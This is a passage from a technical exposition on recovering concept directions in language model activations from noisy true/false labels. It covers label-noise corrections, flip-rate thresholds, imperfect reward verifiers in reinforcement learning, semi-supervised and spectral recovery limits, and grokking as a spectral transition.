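The new labels are right on average but much larger. Their mean square is about 11 instead of 1, and it multiplies the variance term (1 − h)/h. With few dimensions that term is tiny, so the size of the labels hardly matters. When d is comparable to n, it matters a lot. El Firdoussi and Seddik used these flip rates with 5,000 samples, ‖μ‖ = 2, γ = 0.1 and two thirds of the samples in the positive class. Their formulas give the following accuracies:

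| Method | d = 50 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | 94% | 68% |
| Unbiased correction | 95% | 70% |
| Optimized label values | 96% | 78% |
| True labels | 98% | 96% |

In 1,000 dimensions, the corrected classifier's average output is still almost the same as with true labels, but its variance is 11 times as large. The correction removes the bias without adding information. If the two flip rates are equal, the correction only multiplies every label by 1/b, which does not change the direction.

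The optimized alternative chooses the two label values that maximize the predicted accuracy. Apart from an overall sign, these values are proportional to the expected true label given the noisy one. In this example, a sample labelled "true" is true 80% of the time, so its expected label is 0.6. A sample labelled "false" is true 53% of the time, because true samples are more common, so its expected label is 0.07. Both kinds of sample get positive weight, in a ratio of 9 to 1.

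The optimized correction also improved accuracy on real data. El Firdoussi and Seddik tested it on Amazon book reviews, using 1,600 samples in 400 dimensions, classes split 30/70, and flip rates of 50% and 40%. They report 55% accuracy without a correction, 60% with the unbiased correction, and 75% with the optimized one, compared with 79% for true labels.

The improvement comes from the unequal classes. If most samples are true and the origin lies midway between the two clusters, the average activation already points towards the true cluster. With balanced classes, the optimized and unbiased label values give the same direction. They also give the same direction for any class sizes if the analyst first subtracts the average activation, as Poulis and colleagues do, because changing the two label values then alters only the length of w. So neither correction improves the estimated direction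 for a centered probe with squared loss, though knowing the flip rates can still help to set the cutoff between "true" and "false".

### The step at one half

One thing does change abruptly in this setting. If more than half the labels are wrong, b is negative and the averaging estimator points towards −v. Its accuracy is

Φ(b‖μ‖² / √(b²‖μ‖² + d/n)),

which for ‖μ‖ = 1 and d = 4,096 gives:

| Flip rate ε | n = 4,096 | n = 40,960 | n = 409,600 |
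|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 78% | 83% |
| 40% | 58% | 70% | 81% |
| 45% | 54% | 62% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 46% | 38% | 24% |
| 60% | 42% | 30% | 19% |

With 4,096 labels, accuracy falls gradually as the flip rate passes one half. As the number of labels n grows, the curve of accuracy against flip rate approaches a step from 84% to 16%. Most of the drop happens at flip rates within about √(d/n)/(2‖μ‖) of one half, which is 5 percentage points for 409,600 labels.

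Beyond the step, the estimator learns the opposite concept, and more data brings its estimate closer to that reversed direction. It still recovers the axis. The overlap, which ignores sign, is the same at 60% flips as at 40%, so anyone who knew that most of the labels were wrong could reverse the estimate. When the two flip rates differ and the classes are balanced, the step is at ε₊ + ε₋ = 1.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a version of this for training data labelled by an AI model and then filtered by an imperfect verifier. Suppose the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labelled examples and a fraction ρ of the wrongly labelled ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data as long as φ(1 − ε) > ρε, so the step moves to

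ε* = 1/(1 + ρ/φ).

With unlimited data, the trained classifier agrees with the best possible one on every example when the noise rate is below ε*, and on none when it is above. Without a filter, φ = ρ and ε* is one half. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to comparable n and d. The critical rate stays the same, but accuracy falls smoothly through 50% as the noise rate rises, and the drop becomes a step only as d/n goes to zero. In the paper's example, a verifier that keeps 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises ε* to 73%.

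Filtering can also help well below the critical rate. For averaging, it replaces b² in the overlap formula with (φ(1 − ε) − ρε)²/(φ(1 − ε) + ρε). At 30% flips, the same verifier discards 35% of the examples but raises this quantity from 0.16 to 0.34, so averaging needs less than half as many labels, counting the discarded ones. A verifier that keeps half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones discards data without lowering the error rate.

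### The same rule in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model by rewarding its answers when an automatic verifier accepts them. The verifier's mistakes act like flipped labels, although the training adjusts how often the model gives each kind of answer rather than estimating a fixed direction.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of this training. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If both kinds of error have rate ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, the same as b. Correct answers become more common when J is positive, become rarer when J is negative, and show no systematic change when J = 0.

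Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
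| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign rule held, but the collapse at J = −0.1 was much larger than the gains at J = 0.3, possibly because answers got longer as the model deteriorated. Answers over the length limit received no reward even if correct, which would have pushed J down further.

In the theory, the number of training steps grows as 1/J, not 1/J², because the theory follows the average update and leaves out the sampling noise that produces the square in the labelling rule. The theory also predicts that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but the experiment was too short to test this. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as is common, the prediction is instead that the model settles at an intermediate accuracy that varies smoothly with J.

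Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derived the factor 1 − 2ε more directly in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Their training method samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the others in its group. Flipping all the rewards in a group exactly reverses these comparisons, so if this happens with probability ε, the average comparison is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. When they trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems, its average score fell from 89% to about 87% at a flip rate of 30%, and dropped substantially at flip rates of 40% and above.

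Flipping the rewards of individual answers at a rate of 10% lowered the best score by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for flipping whole groups. Individual flips also change how much the rewards vary within a group. The method divides by that variation, so the simple factor no longer applies.

Other experiments mostly fit the rule, with some exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Qwen2.5-7B model that scored 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 76% without flips, and failed to learn at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts slower learning. Conversely, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one proposed explanation is that the model had already been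 trained on the test questions. The survey also reports that one standard correction for known error rates becomes noisy as J shrinks, much like the unbiased correction for labels.

All of these results depend on the errors being random. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a weak set of software tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors don't average out however long training continues.

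## What do a few noisy labels add to a large unlabelled sample?

A few hundred noisy labels are often enough to tell which end of PCA's axis means "true". Labels also remove PCA's sharp threshold, and they help most when the unlabelled sample is close to that threshold.

With 8,192 activations from the running example and ‖μ‖ = 1, PCA, which ignores the labels, reaches a squared overlap of 1/3. Averaging label times activation reaches b²/(b² + 1/2), which equals 1/3 at b = 0.5, a flip rate of 25%. Averaging therefore does better than PCA only when fewer than 25% of the labels are flipped. With 4,096 activations or fewer, PCA recovers none of the direction, while averaging 2,048 activations with 25% of their labels flipped still gives a squared overlap of 0.11 and an accuracy of 63%.

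PCA uses only the spread of the activations, and averaging uses only their correlation with the labels, so a method that uses both can beat either one. With 8,192 activations and 25% of the labels flipped, PCA and averaging each give 1/3 and 72% accuracy, while the best possible combination gives about 0.49 and 76%.

### Choosing the sign

The axis that PCA finds from 8,192 unlabelled statements classifies 72% of statements correctly when it points the right way. If 30% of the labels are flipped, they agree with the axis 59% of the time when it points the right way and 41% when it points the wrong way. A majority vote over about 170 of these labels therefore picks the right direction with 99% confidence. Weighting each vote by the size of the statement's projection onto the axis reduces the number of labels needed to about 130.

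Without the unlabelled sample, 170 such labels would give an accuracy of 53%, and averaging would need 12,800 to match PCA's overlap. The number of labels needed to find a direction is proportional to the dimension, but the number needed to choose between the two ends of an axis depends instead on the axis's overlap with the concept direction. With an overlap of 0.1, the vote would need about 5,300 labels.

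Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, show that a vanishing fraction of labels is enough to determine the sign of the direction. As the labelled fraction goes to zero, the lowest achievable error approaches that of a method that has no labels but is given the correct sign.

### Why labels smooth out the threshold

The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve. Lelarge and Miolane calculated it for the two-cluster model when a fraction f of the n statements have perfect labels. Let c be the overlap of the best estimate, and let q measure how well the best method knows the true labels in the sample, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certain). In the limit, they satisfy two equations:

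c² = αλq / (1 + αλq)

q = f + (1 − f)F(λc²)

F(s) is the average of tanh(s + g√s) over a standard normal g. It rises from 0 to 1 and is close to s when s is small. The equation for c² gives the direction we can estimate from what we know about the labels, and at q = 1 it is the averaging formula for perfect labels. The equation for q gives what we know about the labels once we have a direction. We know f of them for certain and estimate the rest from the projections of their activations.

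*Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling* (Léger and Couillet, 2024) extends the result to labels that are right only with some probability. A label with flip rate ε counts as approximately b² of a perfect label, so fb² replaces f. This approximates F to within 7%. With 30% of labels flipped, labelling all 8,192 statements is worth roughly as much as labelling 1,300 of them perfectly and leaving the rest unlabelled. In simulations with 1,000 samples in 200 dimensions, the number of uncertain labels that Léger and Couillet's algorithm needed for a given error matched this rule.

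Without any labels, c = 0 and q = 0 always solve the equations, because knowing nothing about the direction means knowing nothing about the labels, and vice versa. If we start from a tiny overlap and apply the equations in turn, each round multiplies c² by αλ², so the overlap grows only if αλ² > 1, which is the BBP condition.

With labels, q is at least fb², so c can't be zero. Well below the threshold and with few labels, the solution is approximately

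c² = αλfb² / (1 − αλ²).

The numerator is what the labels would give alone, and the unlabelled statements multiply it by 1/(1 − αλ²). At ‖μ‖ = 1, this factor is 2 for n = 2,048 and grows without limit as n approaches 4,096. At that threshold the approximation fails, and c² is close to √(fb²/2). The first labels therefore bring the largest gains there, since quadrupling the number of labels only doubles the squared overlap.

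The following table shows the squared overlaps for 1,000 labels with 30% flips, where n counts all statements, labelled or not:

| Statements n | PCA, no labels | Averaging the 1,000 labels | Best use of both | Accuracy of the best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 64% |
| 8,192 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 20,480 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 80% |

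At n = 4,096, the labels and the unlabelled sample are each of little use alone, but together they do as well as averaging about 3,700 labels. By n = 20,480, the labels add little beyond the sign of the direction. Combining the two still gives a small gain over PCA, but part of that gain comes from the two-cluster shape of the data, which PCA ignores, rather than from the labels.

Lelarge and Miolane likewise conclude that combining labelled and unlabelled data works clearly better than using either alone only in a rather narrow range around the BBP transition. They see the same diminishing returns in MixMatch, an image classifier that learns from both labelled and unlabelled pictures. Its error rate on a standard test was 11.1% with 250 labels and 6.2% with 4,000, while ordinary training on all 50,000 labels gave 4.2%.

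Adding unlabelled data of a different kind would not smooth the transition in this way. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models* considers several noisy matrices with correlated hidden directions. For two matrices of equal strength s whose hidden directions have correlation ρ, the joint threshold is s(1 + ρ²) = 1, with s scaled so that each matrix's own threshold is 1. Two matrices of strength 0.6 with correlation 0.9 therefore allow recovery together, though neither does alone. But the transition remains sharp and the sign unknown. Reversing all the hidden directions leaves such data unchanged, so zero overlap is always a solution unless something breaks this symmetry, as labels that are right on average do.

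### What an unlabelled statement is worth

The same equations give an exchange rate between labelled and unlabelled data. Adding one unlabelled statement improves the best estimate as much as adding F(λc²) perfectly labelled ones. Léger and Couillet point out that this value depends only on how accurately the task can be done, since the best accuracy is Φ(√(λc²)):

| Current accuracy | Value in perfectly labelled statements | Value in statements with 30% flips |
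|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Once the classifier is 90% accurate, a noisy label adds almost nothing to the value of an activation, because the classifier's prediction is much more reliable than the label. When the classifier is only 60% accurate, most of the value of a labelled activation comes from its label.

These figures assume the best possible method. Lelarge and Miolane's optimal classifier averages over every direction compatible with the data, and this average is generally hard to compute exactly. Léger and Couillet's algorithm performs almost as well in the two-cluster model, but real activations contain many large features besides the concept.

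### How many components to keep

If political leaning or sentence length varies more than truth, the top component is the wrong axis, and flipping its sign won't help. A common remedy is to keep several components and use the labels to set their weights. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well this works. The method runs PCA on n_u unlabelled activations, keeps the top k components, and fits an unpenalized linear regression on them using n_l separate labelled examples. Each label is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus Gaussian noise, so flipped true/false labels fit the model only approximately.

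They divide the error in the estimated weights into three parts:

- **Missing signal** is the part of the target direction that the regression can't recover, either because PCA discarded it or because there are fewer labels than components.
- **Leaked signal** arises because the spike makes the discarded components correlate with the retained ones. The regression then gives retained components some weight that belongs to discarded ones. This part was small in the cases they plotted.
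- **Variance** comes from label noise and from discarded signal that acts like noise. It is proportional to k/(n_l − k) when k is below n_l, and to n_l/(k − n_l) when k is above it.

Keeping more components leaves out less of the signal but can increase the variance, which becomes infinite at k = n_l. An unpenalized probe has the same interpolation peak at n = d, but here the analyst can move away from it by changing k.

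Keeping all components works best when there are few labels and few unlabelled activations, because PCA can't yet identify which components matter. With many unlabelled activations but few labels, keeping very few components works best. With many labels, keeping nearly all of them is best again, since the regression can estimate the weights directly.

When n_l is below d, the error has one minimum at small k and another at large k, and the best k jumps between them. Njaradi and colleagues approximate where this happens by comparing k = 1 with k = d. With 500 dimensions, a spike of λ = 4 along the target direction, a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 (the squared length of the weight vector divided by the noise variance) and 100 labels, one component gives a lower error than all 500 once there are more than about 125 unlabelled activations. With 250 labels, the threshold is about 400.

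When n_l is above d, the choice can change gradually. Keeping everything is locally best only if

n_l > d(1 + 1/(SD)),

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio and D is the rate at which the last components add signal. If the target lies exactly along the spike and n_u > d, then D = (1 + λ)(d/n_u)/(λ + √(d/n_u))². In the running example with 40,960 unlabelled activations, we can treat the labels as a linear signal plus noise, which gives S = 0.5 for perfect labels and 0.043 for 30% flips. It is then worth discarding components until there are about 75,000 perfect labels, or 820,000 noisy ones.

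Discarding components is riskier when the target isn't exactly along the spike. With unlimited unlabelled data, D becomes 1 − r², where r is the overlap between the target and the spike. If r = 1, keeping only a few components is always best. Otherwise, keeping all of them becomes best with enough labels, because labels can't recover what PCA has discarded. A ridge penalty also makes discarding components less useful, since it already removes the interpolation peak.

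Njaradi and colleagues measure their exchange rate as the drop in error from one more unlabelled sample divided by the drop from one more labelled sample, at the best k. For 500 dimensions and the same spike and signal-to-noise ratio as above, the rate is above 1 over a broad region with moderate to large n_u. An unlabelled sample helps more than a labelled one there because the two-stage method doesn't use the labelled activations for PCA. This could never happen with the best possible method, since a labelled activation contains everything an unlabelled one does. Before paying for more labels, an analyst should add the labelled activations to the PCA sample, provided both come from the same kind of text.

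### A check on language models

Njaradi and colleagues tested the predictions on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout pretraining. They used the training step as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled data. For each of ten saved copies of the 70-million-parameter model, they ran PCA on activations from pretraining text, then used 100 to 67,349 labels to train linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews.

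With 2,000 labels, the later copies did best with fewer components, as the theory predicts. With the full dataset, keeping nearly all components was best. With 100 labels, the best number of components, k, was high again but unstable, which they attribute to sentiment being poorly aligned with the largest components. Choosing k well always matched or beat using all 512 dimensions. But choosing k also takes labels, and Lelarge and Miolane warn that with very few labels the validation set is too small for tuning.

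They also replaced some training labels with random ones, which halves to give the flip rate for a two-way task. The best number of components for sentiment, averaged over model copies and label counts, fell steadily:

| Flip rate | Pythia-70M, out of 512 | Pythia-410M, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 327 | 602 |
| 10% | 295 | 504 |
| 25% | 245 | 406 |
| 40% | 154 | 253 |

Across nine language tasks, the average best number fell by 40% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one between no noise and the highest noise level. But the best number rose on the smallest task, which had 634 training examples. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and an unusual validation set.

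These results support the general trend of the prediction better than its details. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, the sentiment probes did best with about a quarter to a third of the components, far more than expected under a single-spike model with a perfectly aligned concept. The experiments measured classification accuracy, so they don't show how close any probe came to a true sentiment direction.

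### When labels replace computation

Labels can also reduce the computation needed to find a sparse concept, one with only m nonzero coordinates. Without labels, exhaustive search can find weaker concepts than any known fast algorithm can. In *More Supervision, Less Computation*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed how randomly flipped labels change this gap when d is much larger than n and m is much smaller than √d.

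Up to constants, the smallest ‖μ‖² that any method can detect is the smaller of

√(m log d / n) and m log d / (b²n).

For fast algorithms, it is the smaller of

m/√n and m log d / (b²n).

The term with b² is the same in both because using the labels requires no search. An analyst can average label times activation separately for each coordinate and look for the largest average. For a coordinate of the concept, this average is about b‖μ‖/√m, while the largest of d noise averages is about √(log d / n). Comparing the two gives the term with b².

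As the labels improve, fast algorithms benefit before the statistical limit does:

| Label signal b | Effect of better labels |
|---|---|
| Below (log² d / n)^(1/4) | No improvement in either limit |
| Between that and (m log d / n)^(1/4) | Fast algorithms improve and the gap narrows |
| Above (m log d / n)^(1/4) | Both limits improve together and there is no gap |

If we take the unknown constants to be 1, then for d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and m = 20, the gap starts to narrow when the flip rate falls below about 24% and disappears below about 18%. In the top row of the table, the labels carry some information, but too little to change the order of magnitude of the weakest detectable concept.

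The limit on fast algorithms covers only those that work through averages over the data, including gradient methods and many other standard algorithms. It doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture about computational hardness. The limit also applies to estimation, because a sufficiently accurate estimate of the direction and its strength would solve the detection problem.

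## What if the labels carry no average signal along the concept?

Averaging the product of label and activation works when statements labeled "true" tend to have larger projections onto the concept direction than those labeled "false". But if statements with large positive and large negative projections are both labeled "true", their activations cancel in the average. Averaging then never recovers the direction, however many labels we collect. Other methods can recover it, but only above a threshold.

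Suppose the activations are standard Gaussian in all 4,096 dimensions. The variance along v is then 1, as in every other direction, so unlabelled activations contain no information about v. Let z = v·x be the projection, and let the clean label y be +1 if |z| is above its median of 0.674 and −1 otherwise. Recovering v efficiently takes about 5,600 labels if all are clean, or about 34,800 if 30% are flipped.

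### The information exponent and the generative exponent

Theorists classify such problems using the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is standard Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 whose polynomial correlates with the label. The label tanh(z) has exponent 1 because it rises with z. The median label has exponent 2 because E[yz] = 0 but E[y(z² − 1)] = 0.857. Random flips multiply each of the label's correlations by b = 1 − 2ε, so they don't change the exponent unless b = 0.

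*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced this exponent to predict how long gradient descent takes if it uses each sample only once. The higher the exponent, the flatter the loss is around a random start, where the overlap is only about 1/√d. Except in the simplest tasks, gradient descent uses almost all the data to reach an overlap clearly above zero, then progresses quickly.

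A high information exponent can be misleading, because transforming the labels may lower it. Take y = z³ − 3z, which has exponent 3. It exceeds 2 only when z does, so replacing y with 1 when it is above 2 and 0 otherwise gives a label with exponent 1, and averaging works. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent as the lowest positive degree k at which the average of the k-th Hermite polynomial of z, given the label, is not always zero. They prove that this equals the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can give, so it is 1 for y = z³ − 3z.

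Transforming the labels doesn't help when they are true/false. Any transformation of a two-valued label only rescales and shifts it, so it still correlates with the same polynomials. The two exponents are therefore always equal for such labels, and the median label has a generative exponent of 2.

The exponents determine how the number of samples grows with the dimension, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

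| Exponent | Gradient descent using each sample once (information exponent) | Best efficient methods (generative exponent) | The same at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d, with no threshold | 4,096 |
| 2 | d | d, with a threshold | 4,096 |
| 3 | d² | d^(3/2) | 262,000 |
| 4 | d³ | d² | 17 million |

With unlimited computing time, order d samples are enough in every row. Damian and colleagues prove that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least as many samples as the third column lists, though the proof for one class relies on an unproven conjecture. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound.

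Exponents above 2 usually require a precisely tuned label rule. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, argue that a label typically has generative exponent 1 if it distinguishes z from −z and 2 if it doesn't, and that higher values tend to disappear when the rule changes slightly. Suppose the label is the sign of z when |z| is above some cutoff and the opposite sign below it. The exponent is 3 only if the cutoff is exactly √(2 ln 2), about 1.177. But the problem can still be hard in practice when the cutoff is merely close to that value. Moving it to 1.2 lowers the exponent to 1, but the average signal is then so weak that averaging needs about 9 million labels to reach a squared overlap of one half.

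### Comparing covariances instead of averages

If the label depends on the size of the projection, activations labelled +1 vary more along v than activations labelled −1. We can look for this difference with a label-weighted covariance matrix,

D = (1/n)(T(y₁)x₁x₁ᵀ + … + T(yₙ)xₙxₙᵀ),

where T assigns a weight to each label. With T(y) = y and equally many labels of each kind, D is half the difference between the covariance matrices of the two groups. Its average is

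E[T(y)] I + E[T(y)(z² − 1)] vvᵀ,

which contains a spike along v even though the unlabelled covariance has none.

A rough calculation gives the threshold. Let h(y) = E[z² − 1 | y], which measures how much a label reveals about the squared projection. The spike has strength E[T(y)h(y)]. Away from the diagonal, the noise entries of D have variance E[T(y)²]/n. If they behaved like the entries of the symmetric noise matrix in Ros's example, the spike would have to exceed √(E[T(y)²]d/n). The best choice of weights is then T proportional to h, and the threshold sampling ratio α satisfies

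1/α = E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, proved that this is the exact threshold for methods of this kind. The best weights are slightly different, and at the threshold they are T(y) = 1 − 1/E[z² | y].

For the median label, the average of z² is 1.857 when y = +1 and 0.143 when y = −1. So h(y) = ±0.857, its square is 0.735, and the threshold is 1/0.735 = 1.36. Random flips multiply h by b = 1 − 2ε, so the threshold becomes 1.36/(1 − 2ε)². At a 30% flip rate, the threshold is 8.5, which gives the 34,800 labels.

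The best weights for clean labels are 0.46 for large projections and −6.0 for small ones. Activations nearly perpendicular to v are more informative because they rule out directions for v. With 30% of labels flipped, the best weights are 0.26 and −0.52, because a "small" label is then too unreliable for such a large weight. Using weights of +1 and −1 instead raises the threshold to about 7,000 clean labels, or 37,800 with 30% flipped.

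With the best weights, the squared overlap is:

| Labels n | No flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20,480 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 40,960 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 81,920 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does with averaging. With averaging, too few labels still give a poor direction, but here 20,480 labels recover the direction very well if they are clean and not at all if 30% are wrong. Marks and Tegmark's largest dataset, with 31,960 statements, would be well above the threshold if its labels were clean and slightly below it if 30% were flipped.

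Below the spectral threshold, a better method wouldn't help. Mondelli and Montanari also derive a lower bound that holds for every method, including exhaustive search. For the median label, this bound equals the spectral threshold when the labels are clean and is within 0.1% of it when 30% of the labels are flipped.

### Exclusive-or labels

A label can also depend on a combination of two directions. An exclusive-or label y is +1 when the projections z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs. Neither projection alone predicts the label, so the label's average product with either projection, or with its size, is zero. But the label does predict the product z₁z₂, which averages 2/π when y = +1 and −2/π when y = −1.

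The average label-weighted covariance therefore has two spikes of opposite sign, one along v₁ + v₂ and one along v₁ − v₂. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, calculate a threshold of π²/4, or about 2.47, labels per dimension. At d = 4,096, that is about 10,100 clean labels, or 63,200 if 30% of the labels are flipped.

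A three-way exclusive-or, the sign of z₁z₂z₃, has no finite threshold in this sense. The label carries no information about any single projection, its square, or the product of two projections, so no fixed multiple of d labels is enough for the efficient methods analyzed. Without noise, linear algebra can solve parity problems quickly, but it fails when some labels are wrong.

Troiani and colleagues derive their thresholds from approximate message passing, which is optimal among a large class of iterative methods that includes gradient descent. Their proof assumes a small amount of prior information about the directions. They conjecture that a random start also works, and their simulations in 500 dimensions are consistent with this. *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (2025) reaches the same thresholds with spectral methods that need no prior information,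 though part of the analysis also relies on conjectures. *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (2025) calculates how well such estimators perform when there are several hidden directions.

### When there are enough labels but too little computing time

Some labels contain enough information to recover the concept direction from far fewer examples than any known efficient method needs. Mondelli and Montanari construct a label that is more likely to be +1 when the projection z is medium-sized. A simple version is +1 when |z| lies between 0.5 and 1.61, and −1 otherwise. These cutoffs make the average of z² the same for both labels, so label-weighted covariances contain no spike at any sampling ratio. Searching over all directions would still succeed with some fixed multiple of d labels, but efficient methods need about d² because this label's generative exponent is 4.

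Noise can create a milder gap between the number of labels needed in principle and the number efficient methods need. Defilippis and colleagues consider numerical labels, such as ratings, equal to √λσ(z) plus Gaussian noise, where σ(−z) = σ(z) and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. As λ goes to zero, the number needed in principle grows as 1/λ, while the number efficient methods need grows as 1/λ^β, where β is the lowest power at which σ(z)^β correlates with z² − 1. For σ(z) = z² − 1, β is 1, so both numbers grow at the same rate. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, β is 2, so a tenfold drop in λ multiplies the number needed in principle by 10 and the number efficient methods need by 100.

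True/false labels with random flips don't have this problem when their exponent is 2. Flips multiply h(y) by exactly b, so both numbers grow as 1/b². An analyst with noisy ratings of a concept can't assume the same.

### How a neural network finds a hard direction

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent rather than label-weighted covariances, but Montanari and Wang show that the two are related. They train the first layer of a two-layer network on labels that depend on a few hidden directions, reusing the same data at every step. They call a hidden direction hard if the label gives no information about the average projection onto it, even when we know the projections onto all the other hidden directions, and easy otherwise. For example, if swapping z₁ and z₂ doesn't change the label, v₁ + v₂ is typically easy and v₁ − v₂ is hard.

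Gradient descent can learn the easy directions in a fixed number of steps, however large the dimension. During those steps the weights stay almost perpendicular to the hard directions, because the gradient has no systematic component along them. Once the gradient is small, further progress depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, so a small random component of the weights in that direction grows at every step.

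For a single neuron with weights θ, the Hessian is

H = (1/n)(g(y₁, θ·x₁)x₁x₁ᵀ + … + g(yₙ, θ·xₙ)xₙxₙᵀ),

where g depends on the loss and the activation function. This is a weighted covariance matrix like D, and it has a BBP transition. Above a certain sampling ratio, a negative eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Below that ratio, none of the lowest eigenvectors does. In effect, gradient descent runs a spectral method whose weights come from the network architecture and the loss rather than from the best choice of T, so it generally needs more data.

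Montanari and Wang measured the difference on phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that record size but not sign. X-ray crystallography is one application. In phase retrieval without noise, the label is y = z², and the formula gives an optimal threshold of 1/E[(z² − 1)²] = 0.5. For a neuron with the GeLU activation function, common in language models, their theory predicts a threshold of about 6.0. At d = 4,096, these thresholds correspond to 2,048 and about 24,600 samples.

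They then trained such neurons in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, 60 times for each setting, and counted a run as successful if the overlap reached 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one at a ratio of about 6. Starting from the best spectral estimate instead of a random vector cut the data needed by about a factor of five. The threshold also depended on the activation function, and was about 3.6 for one that is quadratic near zero and levels off further out.

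The first steps of training make the problem harder. For the GeLU neuron, the predicted threshold rises from about 4.35 at the random starting point to 5.85 after ten steps, and to about 6.05 in the long run. During these first steps, the neuron fits noise in the training data, which changes the weights g.

### Grokking as a spectral transition

These two phases can produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In one run with d = 5,000 and a sampling ratio of 17.5, the GeLU neuron's training loss fell while its test loss stayed near its initial value. After about 80 steps, the overlap with the hidden direction rose towards 1, and the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

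The delay depends on how far the sample is above the threshold of 6.0:

| Sampling ratio | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The neuron never found the direction |
| 10 | It found the direction after about 300 steps |
| 15 | It found the direction after about 100 steps |
| 50 | It learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

Just above the threshold, the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the bulk, so its eigenvector gains little over the others at each step. A flat test loss may therefore mean that the sample is below the threshold because the labels are too few or too noisy, or that it is slightly above the threshold and training stopped too early.

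Montanari and Wang proved the Hessian transition for any fixed number of training steps, both for a single neuron and for very wide networks. The link to what gradient descent eventually learns is a hypothesis. Their simulations support it, but proving it would require following training for a number of steps that grows like log d, which their proof doesn't cover. The result also doesn't show that grokking in language models has the same cause.

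### Wider networks need less data

Adding hidden units can bring the network's threshold closer to the optimum. In *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) study networks that output the average of their units' squared projections. One network with p* units generates the labels, and another with p units learns from them. They calculate when the learner's Hessian at a random starting point first contains information about the hidden directions.

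As p grows, this transition generally occurs at smaller sample sizes. In the limit of many units it reaches p*/2, which is the optimal 0.5 for phase retrieval with one hidden direction. Annesi and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the units' different random views of the data, which approximates the best label-weighted covariance when there are many units. In a few settings, though, a wider network needs slightly more data.

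The transition also tends to become a jump, so finite networks can recover information well below the theoretical threshold, as they did in Bocchi and colleagues' simulations. But these results describe only the start of training. In Montanari and Wang's single-neuron experiments, the threshold rose during training, so a low threshold at the start doesn't guarantee a low one later.

### How an easy direction can reveal a hard one

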